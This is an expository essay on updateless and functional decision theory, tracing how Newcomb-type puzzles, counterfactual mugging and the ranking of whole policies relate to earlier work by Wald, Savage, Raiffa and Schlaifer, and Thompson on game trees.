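# Precedents for updateless decision theory in philosophy and game theory

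## When does choosing a plan differ from choosing an act?

Most decision theorists rank individual acts. They hold that an agent should learn what he can about his situation and then take the act that looks best. A minority rank whole plans instead. They hold that the agent should find the plan that would have looked best before he learned anything, and then do what it prescribes for his situation, even if another act now looks better. Wei Dai proposed such a rule, updateless decision theory (UDT), on the web forum LessWrong in 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out a close relative, FDT, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

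Philosophers, statisticians and game theorists had by then been recommending whole plans for decades, for their own reasons. To judge how much of the newer theories they had already worked out, we need to know when ranking plans leads to a different choice from ranking acts. In most ordinary decisions, both lead to the same choice.

### Policies, priors and two rules for ranking acts

A policy, also called a plan or strategy, is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. "Carry an umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy, while carrying the umbrella this morning is an act. Decision theorists compare both by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the examples with money below, a dollar is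 one unit of utility.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities he holds before he observes anything. When he observes something, he conditions on it by ruling out every possibility it excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. A judgment made with the prior is called ex ante. A decision rule is updateless if an agent who follows it ranks his options ex ante, without conditioning first.

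Two rules for ranking acts dominate the philosophical literature. Both average the values of an act's possible outcomes, but they weight those outcomes by different probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, so the best act is the one he would be happiest to learn he had performed. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between auspiciousness and efficacy. In a stock example, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself does no harm. A follower of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, while a follower of CDT smokes because abstaining cannot remove it. Defenders of EDT have responses to this case, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend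 that philosophers abandon it as confused. Followers of both rules condition on what they have seen before they rank their acts.

### Newcomb's problem, opaque and transparent

Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already filled B if she predicted one-boxing, and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing.

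A follower of EDT calculates that one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so he takes one box. A follower of CDT reasons that his choice cannot change what is already in B. If p is the probability that B is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so he takes both boxes. The predictor has usually predicted this and left B empty, so he usually gets $1,000.

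In a variant that Gary Drescher published in 2006, box B is transparent too. The predictor fills B if she expects that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing B full. The prediction is about what he would do on seeing B full because, if she only had to predict his actual choice, an agent who takes one box when B is full and two when it is empty would make either prediction come true. Followers of both CDT and EDT take both boxes when they see B full, because both theories condition on that observation. Given that B is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking B alone yields $1,000,000.

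If the agent instead chooses before the predictor examines him, he has four policies, because there are two possible observations and two acts for each.

| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected utility ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| take B alone | take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| take B alone | take B alone | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| take both | take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
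| take both | take B alone | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

Under the best policy, he leaves behind $1,000 that he can see. This policy beats always two-boxing not only when the predictor is 99 percent accurate, but whenever it is right more than about 50.03 percent of the time. Yet once he sees a full box, taking both always gains him $1,000. Both calculations are correct, because the first compares policies using the prior, while the second compares acts after the agent has conditioned on what he sees.

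### The hitchhiker and the mugger

Parfit's hitchhiker, a case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. If she leaves him behind, he loses the equivalent of $1,000,000. An agent who follows CDT or EDT would keep the money once in the city, because he would have nothing further to gain by paying. He knows this in the desert, so he cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver probably leaves him to die.

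If the driver is equally good at spotting honest and dishonest promises, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990 ex ante, and a policy of not paying is worth 0.99 × −$1,000,000 = −$990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as between $990,010 and $11,000 for the transparent boxes, because adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes gives the payoffs of the box problem. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would nonetheless pay the driver and take both boxes. They suspect this is because the hitchhiker story makes death in the desert vivid, while the box story draws attention to the visible money, and because cheating someone who has saved your life is also a moral matter.

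An agent who expected either situation would want to bind himself beforehand to the better policy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. A causal decision theorist can reject that inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, defended the general point with a story about a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational even though what he does under its influence is not. The figures alone therefore show that the best policy includes one-boxing in front of a full box, but not that doing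 so is the rational act.

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent who pays gets nothing in return, unlike the hitchhiker, who has already received his ride. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people will do, has tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if he is someone who would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Nesov also rules out the obvious other reasons to pay. The agent learned of the game only after the toss, so he could not have committed to paying, and he will never meet Omega again. Even if physics involves many branching worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so almost no copies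 of the agent receive the $10,000. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay and a follower of UDT pays.

Readers who commented on *Counterfactual Mugging* disagreed about this from the start. One would have agreed to the deal while the odds were even but saw no reason to honor an agreement he had never made. Another held that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y should do X when Y arises. A further comment quoted the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's 2007 account of a very similar puzzle, which he had heard from a physics student named Josh von Korff. In that puzzle, a traveler in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day.

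One commenter proposed a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would *not* have paid Omega. If the agent has a prior chance q of meeting No-mega and 1 − q of playing Omega's game, paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and refusing is worth q × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if q is below about 33 percent. This does not justify refusing in Nesov's story, where Omega has appeared and the prior chance of No-mega is presumably tiny. But the ex ante verdict depends on the prior, and an agent who never conditions on what he learns must still take into account beings he now knows he has not met.

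### When the two methods agree

It is possible to state exactly what is unusual about these cases. Write π for a policy, o for an observation, and π(o) for the act that π assigns to o. The ex ante value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o, π)

where the sum runs over all the observations, P(o | π) is the probability of observing o if the agent's policy is π, and U(o, π) is the utility he can expect from then on. Suppose that the chance of each observation is the same under every policy, so that P(o | π) is simply P(o). Suppose also that what follows an observation depends only on the act he takes there, so that U(o, π) is simply U(o, π(o)). Then

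V(π) = Σ P(o) × U(o, π(o))

Each act now appears in one term and nowhere else. Changing what the agent would do after one observation leaves every other term as it was, so he reaches the largest total by making each term as large as possible separately. P(o) is a fixed positive number, and multiplying by it cannot change which act comes out on top. For each o he therefore picks the act with the highest expected utility given o. An agent who waits for the observation, conditions on it and then ranks his acts does the same thing. (Observations with a prior probability of zero are an exception, since no act assigned to them affects the total. Ties can also go either way.)

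In the umbrella example, suppose the forecast is rain on 40 percent of mornings, and that it rains after three in four rain forecasts and one in ten dry ones. Carrying the umbrella lowers utility by 1 and a soaking lowers it by 5. Leaving the umbrella at home therefore has an expected loss of 3.75 after a rain forecast and 0.5 after a dry one, so an agent who waits and conditions on the forecast carries it only when the forecast is rain. That policy is also the best ex ante, with an expected utility of 0.4 × −1 + 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.7. Always carrying the umbrella comes to −1, never carrying it to −1.8, and carrying it only after a dry forecast to −2.1.

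*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) makes much the same point in words, saying that conditioning on one's observations is usually the best policy. It adds that an agent who selects policies can always imitate one who conditions, but not vice versa, so the policy selector does better whenever the two methods differ. That is correct if we score the agents ex ante. It won't persuade someone who thinks that, once the box is full, only the payoffs from then on count.

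### Four ways the agreement fails

When a predictor is involved, the probability of an observation depends on the agent's policy. The agent sees a full transparent box with probability 0.99 if his policy is to take only box B when he sees it full, and with probability 0.01 if his policy is to take both. His policy therefore affects both how likely he is to see a full box and how much he gets when he does. If he conditions on seeing the full box, he leaves the first effect, which is the larger one, out of his expected-value calculation. The online reference article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces would be a good enough predictor. If the hitchhiker's life is valued at $1,000,000, each percentage point added to his chance of survival is worth $10,000, ten times the fare.

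In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent's policy, but his payoff on heads depends on what he would do on tails. Paying on tails costs him $100 if the coin lands tails and earns him $10,000 if it lands heads, so both amounts count toward his expected payoff. Once he conditions on tails, he drops the $10,000 and counts only the $100 loss.

The agreement can also fail when the agent meets the same decision point twice and cannot tell the two occasions apart. The best-known example is the absent-minded driver, who forgets whether he has already passed an exit. A single entry in his policy covers both occasions, and what his act achieves on one depends on what he does on the other.

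The remaining failure comes from the agent's preferences, not from predictors or memory. The derivation assumed that the agent values a policy by a weighted sum, and people whose preferences are not of the expected-utility form have no such sum to split. The classic illustration is by the economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives this version. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. Tickets 35 to 100 pay $2,400 whatever the agent chooses. For tickets 1 to 34, the agent can choose a safe option, which pays $2,400, or a risky one, which pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500 on the others. People tend to choose the safe option. If tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing instead and all else stays the same, people tend to choose the risky one.

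Suppose the agent chooses only after hearing that the ticket is among the first 34. The remaining possible outcomes are the same in both problems. If he ignores the tickets that can no longer come up (a principle called separability), he will choose the same way in both, so in one of them he will abandon the plan he preferred at the start. The economist Peter Hammond showed that only an agent who maximizes expected utility and conditions on what he learns can always count on carrying out the plan he first ranked best. This result must be about decision trees without predictors, because such an agent also abandons his best plan when he faces the transparent boxes.

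Each precedent for the updateless theories grew out of one or more of these failures. The moral philosopher David Gauthier considered partners who can tell what sort of person they are dealing with, so that the offers someone gets depend on his policy. Christopher Meacham started from agents who would gain by binding themselves in advance, as the man in front of the transparent boxes would. Edward McClennen wanted to defend people with preferences like those in Allais's example and explain how they could stick to a plan. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, considered players who all reason alike, so that the same reasoning determines what they all do and no one's payoff depends on his own act alone. The game theorists who argued over the absent-minded driver tried to determine what a plan is worth to someone who cannot remember how much of it he has carried out.

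## What do updateless and functional decision theory say?

Between 2009 and 2020, Yudkowsky, Dai and a few collaborators published a series of closely related decision theories, mostly on LessWrong or through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. The theories draw on two ideas: evaluating options from the prior, and treating the agent as a computation that may run in several places, such as his own head and a predictor's model of him. A theory can adopt either idea without the other, so an earlier writer may have anticipated only one of them.

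### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) treats the agent as a computation but still lets the agent condition on what it observes. Yudkowsky had alluded to TDT on LessWrong for some time before he summarized it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). In short, the agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it implements, including in every other place where that computation is run or simulated.

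Yudkowsky explains the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both multiplying 123 by 456. Suppose an observer knows the exact physical state of each. Under standard causal reasoning, he should then learn nothing new about the Venus display from the Mars display, because he already knows everything that causes either of them. Yet if he has not done the multiplication himself and hears that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, he will conclude that the Venus one does too. He learns something because he knew all the physical facts but not the product of the two numbers.

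Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the causal graph, a diagram in which nodes stand for variables and arrows for influences. The new node stands for the unknown result of the computation, and arrows run from it to both displays. An agent's decision gets the same kind of node. When considering an act, the agent supposes that this node has a different value and works out what else would change. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the node to the agent's act and to the predictor's forecast, so the agent imagines both changing together and takes one box.

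Yudkowsky and Soares later named this relation subjunctive dependence. When two systems compute the same function, the behavior of both depends on that function, so supposing a different output means supposing that both behave differently. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe copies down whatever a calculator displays, she would have written something else if the output had been different. A coincidental similarity is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

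Even an accurate prediction may not depend on the agent's decision in the way functional decision theory requires. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes a case in which 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed agent who follows functional decision theory takes both boxes, because the prediction would be the same whatever he decided. If the predictor instead used an imperfect model of the agent, the prediction would still depend on his decision, though less strongly than if the predictor had a perfect copy of him.

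A follower of TDT pays the driver who rescued him from the desert. Even in the city, he can work out that if his computation had produced a refusal, she would have left him behind. But in counterfactual mugging, he conditions on tails and sees no reason to pay, like followers of CDT and EDT. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, TDT suits problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the observations he actually gets. Updateless theories also cover problems in which the payoff depends on what he would have done given other observations. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his summary that Nesov and Dai might have solved a problem that TDT left open.

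Yudkowsky (2010) gave a fuller account in *Timeless Decision Theory*, presenting TDT as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. He also pointed out an awkward consequence. A deterministic computation has only one possible output, so the agent could not logically have chosen any of the options it considers and rejects. It can consider them only because it does not yet know which output is the real one. Supposing that a computation has an output it does not have is called a logical counterfactual, and nobody has a complete account of how to reason from one.

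### Wei Dai's updateless theory

Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) six days before Yudkowsky's summary. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon, so he had tried to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own. The name "updateless decision theory" came later. Arbital credits Nesov as co-inventor. The *Timeline of decision theory* lists a 2006 mailing-list message that Dai later described as an early form of the theory.

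Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. Possible worlds are programs, some of which call S as a subroutine. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y. The choice also affects programs that contain a different subroutine logically equivalent to S. S comes with a list of the world programs it cares about and a utility function over the ways they might run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility.

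Counterfactual mugging can be written as a short program. The agent starts with $100, and the coin is labeled as in Nesov's story (Dai swaps heads and tails). On tails, the program runs S with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give". On heads, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "tails" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give". If the prediction is accurate, returning "give" gives an average balance of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050. Any other answer leaves the agent with $100, so before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more.

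S never conditions on "tails" in this calculation. It uses the input only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. If S finds that a program never calls it with the input X and does not otherwise depend on its output for X, S can ignore that program.

Dai uses another example to show that an updateless agent can still respond to evidence as a Bayesian would. Balls are drawn one at a time, without replacement, from an urn holding five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red and is scored for accuracy with a logarithmic rule. The answers that maximize the average score over all possible orders are the ones a Bayesian would give: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An agent who never updates still gives different answers after different draws, because the best rule for answering depends on what has been drawn.

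To work out what follows from returning Y, S uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that S has not proved. Dai assumed such a subroutine without saying how to build it, which left a large gap in the theory.

### Why UDT 1.1 ranks policies

In the 2009 version, now known as UDT 1.0, the agent receives an input and then chooses the best output for that input alone, evaluating each possible output using its prior. Dai had assumed that choosing outputs this way would produce the best overall policy, but in February 2010 he published a counterexample.

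Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

Suppose copy 1 is considering A. He needs to know what choosing A implies about copy 2's choice. If it implies copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies copy 2 chooses B, and he expects nothing either way. If it implies copy 2 chooses B, then by the same symmetry he expects $10 either way, so he might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons identically and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

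Dai's remedy, UDT 1.1, has the agent put his number aside and rank all four policies: A on both numbers, B on both, A on 1 and B on 2, or B on 1 and A on 2. The last two are worth $10 to each copy. If both copies break the tie in the same way, both select, say, A on 1 and B on 2. Each then looks at his number and does what the policy prescribes for it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the general rule as

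EU(π) = Σ M(π, E) × U(E)

where π is a policy, E is a possible history of the world programs, and M(π, E) is the weight that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to that history if he implements π. He finds the best π before he considers any input, and on receiving X he returns π(X).

One LessWrong reader argued that the change was unnecessary because UDT 1.0 allows a mathematical intuition that links copy 1 choosing A with copy 2 choosing B, and an agent with that intuition would succeed. Another reader called this cheating, because it means picking the strategies first and then describing them as intuition.

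A second case, from LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory, shows that the trouble can arise without ties. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers him $10 or $20. He gets nothing if his answer differs from the one he would have given had the coin landed the other way. If his prior makes it likely that he would have said $10 in the other case, then under UDT 1.0 he says $10. He can't improve on saying $10 on both sides by changing just one answer, because the two answers would then differ. To be sure of finding the better policy, which is to say $20 on both sides, he has to compare whole policies.

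Dai's remedy works when all the agents run the same code and want the same things. He took the example as a bad sign for the harder problem of agents with different preferences. He had hoped that such agents could reach a fair outcome by considering how their decisions correlate, but in the example two copies of one agent failed to coordinate through correlation alone.

### Policy selection without logical counterfactuals

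Soares and Fallenstein separated the two ideas in Dai's theory and named them policy selection and logical counterfactuals. They described policy selection as following Gauthier's work and noted that Dai's procedure resembled one of Meacham's. They wrote that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had independently arrived at the view of the agent as an algorithm.

They also showed that policy selection alone can protect a causal decision theorist from extortion. In their example, a researcher who can predict an AI system from its source code threatens it with a computer virus. If she releases the virus, she and the system will each lose at least $150 million unless the system pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident of payment. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. A system that selected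 its policy beforehand would refuse, so she would have no reason to release the virus.

Now suppose she obtained the system's original code before it chose a policy, and she predicts its behavior by working through that code. Nothing the system does now can causally affect the old code or her reading of it. If it selects its policy by causal reasoning, it concludes that refusing cannot prevent the attack, and pays. A system that follows UDT treats the researcher's analysis as another run of its own computation. It supposes that both runs end in refusal, expects her to foresee this, and refuses.

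### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT in 2017, in a paper they revised the following year, as a rival to EDT and CDT within a common framework. All three theories tell the agent to maximize expected utility. For an act a and an observation o,

EU(a) = Σ P(a → w; o) × U(w)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes w, and P(a → w; o) is the probability of w in the hypothetical scenario in which the agent observes o and does a. The theories differ over how to construct that scenario.

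In EDT, the probability is P(w | o, a). The agent conditions on his observation o and his act a, so any correlation between the act and the rest of the world affects the probability.

CDT uses P(w | o, do(a)). The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention. The agent sets the node for his act to a, recalculates everything downstream of it in the causal graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. The contents of the opaque box are not downstream of his act, so they do not change.

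Functional decision theory (FDT) uses the probability P(w | do(F(o) = a)), where F is the agent's decision function. The agent intervenes on the function's output, which changes everything that depends on that output, including predictions of it.

FDT also uses the observation o differently. In the formulas for EDT and CDT, o is evidence, and the agent has already ruled out whatever conflicts with it. In FDT, o is only the input to F. Consider the man who sees that transparent box B is full and who would take both boxes if it were empty. To evaluate taking both now, he supposes that his function returns "take both" on the input "full", in which case the predictor would probably have left B empty. His expected payoff is therefore $990,010 if he takes only B and $11,000 if he takes both, so he takes only B.

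In this formula, FDT ranks acts, as UDT 1.0 does. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that they prefer a version in which the agent ranks policies. They add that the difference matters in some multi-agent problems, but not in any problem the paper discusses. LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* states that FDT has replaced TDT.

| Theory | Evaluates from the prior? | Treats the agent as a computation? | What it ranks |
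|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | no | no | acts |
| CDT with policy selection | yes | no | policies |
| TDT | no | yes | acts |
| UDT 1.0 | yes | yes | acts |
| UDT 1.1 | yes | yes | policies |
| FDT, as formalized in 2017 | yes | yes | acts |
| FDT, as its authors prefer it | yes | yes | policies |

Levinstein and Soares presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy* with the slogan that one should intervene on one's algorithm rather than one's action. They argued for it using cases where they thought the right answer was less disputed than in Newcomb's problem.

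One of these comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells a man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man will die if they are in the same city, and Death has already chosen between Damascus and Aleppo by perfectly predicting where the man will go. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin to decide for him, and Death cannot predict how it will land. He values his life at $1,000. If he follows CDT, he treats Death's location as fixed. Whatever probability he assigns to Death being in each city, at least one city gives him an even or better chance of survival, worth at least $500. Buying the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, so he doesn't buy it, and he dies. If he follows FDT, he supposes that Death's prediction matches whatever he decides, so choosing either city without the coin is worth nothing, and he buys the coin. A follower of EDT also buys it, so the case counts against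 CDT without favoring FDT over EDT.

Levinstein and Soares use a blackmail letter to separate FDT from EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumor of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying would mean that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is t, a policy of paying costs her $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t) on average, because the letter reaches a payer only when the house is sound. A policy of refusing costs her only $1,000,000 × t on average, so FDT recommends refusing. (Levinstein and Soares charge the payer the $1,000 whether or not there are termites, which does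 not change the ranking.)

### Causal or evidential hypotheticals?

Dai does not accept all of FDT. From the beginning, he described his approach as evidential and Yudkowsky's as causal. To evaluate a policy, Dai's agent provisionally assumes that its own code is equivalent to that policy, then recalculates the probability of everything else, including mathematical facts it is unsure of. It does not cut any arrows in a graph. Soares, as quoted on LessWrong, said that Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal-style graphs. Soares gave this as one reason for not calling the new theory UDT, and recalled it as a reason Dai declined to be a co-author. Dai has since explained that he finds the evidential method simpler and more elegant and knows of no compelling argument for the graphs. He also thought that if he co-authored a paper about the causal version, readers would wonder what had changed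 his mind.

The termite letter does not settle this dispute, because an agent who ranks policies using her prior will refuse to pay even if she reasons evidentially. Before any letter arrives, the homeowner's policy is no evidence about termites. EDT gets the case wrong because it evaluates her options after conditioning on the letter.

The evidential and graph-based versions of FDT also each need something that nobody has yet supplied. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an evidential version may be possible, but they say it needs probabilities conditional on false mathematical statements, for which they had no formal definition. Their own version needs a graph of what depends on the agent's function, and they call deriving this graph perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

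### Simple and general UDT

In most of these puzzles, the agent knows from the setup where his decision matters. For instance, he knows that the predictor has modeled him and what she did with the result. Vladimir Slepnev, who has written many LessWrong posts on UDT, calls the theory for such cases "simple UDT". The agent has a list of the possible histories and knows where he, or any other instance of him, appears in each. He picks the strategy with the best expected result.

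"General UDT" is for problems that come without those labels. Slepnev's example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. The grid contains computers running the agent's program, perhaps several with different designs. The program receives a complete description of the starting grid and must produce the outputs that lead to the best future for the grid. Since some automata can run backward as well as forward, the program cannot rely on a general notion of cause and effect. It has to find its own instances in the description and work out what follows logically from each possible output. The problem is then of the simple kind. Slepnev says that many parts of general UDT remain unsolved, mainly those involving uncertainty over logical facts and reasoning with limited computing power.

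Slepnev, by contrast, regards simple UDT as complete and correct wherever it applies, but he does not claim that it is new. He calls it a reformulation of a kind of single-player game well known in game theory. He admits that it could be summed up as modeling the whole problem as such a game and playing the best strategy, and that readers might then wonder why it needed so much discussion. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), an early explainer on LessWrong, similarly described a small mathematical lesson that readers could easily separate from the surrounding discussion of AI. Slepnev's answer is that people who don't know the lesson still get confused. They approach the absent-minded driver problem by first asking how likely it is that they are at one exit or the other, a question that simple UDT leaves out by design.

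## Was choosing whole strategies already standard in game theory and statistics?

Slepnev was right that choosing a whole strategy was not new. Game theorists had been reducing games to a single choice of strategy since the 1940s, and statisticians soon did the same for experiments. Most saw this as a convenient way to describe a problem, not as advice to stick to a plan after it stops looking best.

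### A single choice at the start

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first described a game as a sequence of moves. Game theorists now draw this as a tree and call it the extensive form. Each branching point is a player's decision or a chance event, and each endpoint gives the payoffs. When a player cannot tell some of his decision points apart, those points form one information set.

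Von Neumann and Morgenstern supposed that each player chooses a complete strategy before play begins. The chosen strategies and chance together determine everything that happens, so the game tree can be replaced by a table of strategies and payoffs, called the normal form or strategic form. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, compare strategies to books of instructions. All players pick their books at the same time and have no decisions left to make after that.

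The statistician Abraham Wald applied the idea to experiments, most fully in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Wald's decision function is a policy, since it assigns an act to every set of data a statistician might observe. He treated the choice among such functions as a game against Nature.

Suppose a buyer must accept or reject a batch of goods. Accepting a bad batch costs him $100, and rejecting a good one costs him $20. A test flags 90 percent of bad batches and 10 percent of good ones. His prior probability that the batch is bad is 20 percent.

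| Rule | Average loss if the batch is good | Average loss if it is bad | Average loss ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept unless the test flags it | $2 | $10 | $3.60 |
| always reject | $20 | $0 | $16 |
| always accept | $0 | $100 | $20 |
| accept only if the test flags it | $18 | $90 | $32.40 |

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), called this kind of calculation normal-form analysis. In their extensive-form analysis, the buyer waits for the test result and conditions on it. After a flag, the batch is bad with probability 0.69. He expects to lose $69 by accepting and $6 by rejecting, so he rejects. Without a flag, the probability is 0.03. He expects to lose about $3 by accepting and $19 by rejecting, so he accepts. These choices match the rule in the top row, with the same average loss of $3.60. Raiffa and Schlaifer treated the two analyses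 as interchangeable. The agreement result applies here because the buyer's rule doesn't influence the batch or the test result.

Wald often worked without a prior, and then the two methods can give different answers. One of his criteria was minimax, which favors the rule with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Of the four rules in the table, accepting unless the test flags the batch has the smallest worst-case expected loss, at $10. (Choosing at random between this rule and always rejecting can reduce that to about $7.) But a buyer who waits for the result and then applies minimax to his two acts will reject the batch whatever the test shows, because even an unflagged batch could be bad and cost him $100, while rejecting costs him at most $20. A statistician who used minimax therefore had a practical reason to rank whole rules, even though no one was predicting him.

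### Savage's two proverbs

Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), defined an act as anything that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. A plan that depends on future news also assigns a consequence to every state, so Savage could treat it as a single act. *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans* (Grant, Roorda and Yang, 2022) gives the example of an investor who will choose between a wind farm and a small nuclear reactor after a presidential election. With two possible winners and two projects, she has four plans. Each fixes her return in every state of the world, so she can compare all four before the election.

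Savage contrasted the proverb "look before you leap" with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and based his theory on the first. Taken to its limit, this approach would require a person to choose one policy for the rest of her life, covering everything she might ever learn. Savage called that ridiculous because no human being could do it, not because she might regret the policy later. He therefore advised people to apply the theory to small, isolated decisions. Dai's algorithm, which considers all the worlds it might be in, is close to the ideal that Savage thought no human could achieve.

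Savage had little reason to ask what an agent should do if her policy later looked wrong. If we set aside cases with predictors, someone who maximizes expected utility never faces that problem, as Jaffray (1999) notes in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*.

### When are two trees the same game?

If the normal form contains everything that matters, two trees with the same normal form should count as the same game. The economist Reinhard Selten's story of a chain store offers a small tree on which to test this. A competitor decides whether to enter a town where the store has a branch. If he stays out, he gets 1 and the store gets 5. If he enters, the store either cooperates, which gives each of them 2, or fights a price war, which gives each of them 0. In the normal form, with the entrant's payoff first, this becomes:

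| | Store cooperates if he enters | Store fights if he enters |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Entrant stays out | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |

F. B. Thompson's *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form* (1952), written for the RAND Corporation, describes four ways to change a game tree without changing its reduced normal form. In the reduced normal form, a player's strategies are merged if they give the same payoffs whatever the other players do. Thompson proved that these four changes can turn any tree into any other with the same reduced normal form. The philosopher W. V. Quine had worked on a similar problem with Krentel and McKinsey in *A Simplification of Games in Extensive Form* (1951). The names below for the four changes are from Osborne and Rubinstein's *A Course in Game Theory*.

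- *Addition of a superfluous move.* In Selten's tree, the store moves only after entry. Suppose it must now choose between fighting and cooperating in every case, without knowing whether the competitor has entered. If he has stayed out, its choice has no effect, so the table stays the same.
- *Interchange of moves.* The store now chooses without knowing what the entrant did, so it may as well choose first, provided that he does not learn its choice.
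- *Coalescing of moves.* Suppose that a competitor who enters must then decide between a large shop and a small one. He learns nothing between the two decisions, so a single choice among staying out, opening a large shop and opening a small one can replace them.
- *Inflation–deflation.* Suppose that the competitor must later set a high or low advertising budget for his whole business, whether or not he entered. If he remembers whether he entered, he has eight strategies: two choices about entry, times two budgets in case he enters, times two in case he doesn't. But a budget for the case that he has himself ruled out never matters, so only four of the eight differ in their effects. Those four match the strategies he would have if he forgot whether he had entered.

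Elmes and Reny (1994) argued in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games* that inflation–deflation does change a game's strategic features. They showed that, in games where players forget nothing, Thompson's other three changes are enough without it if one of them is modified.

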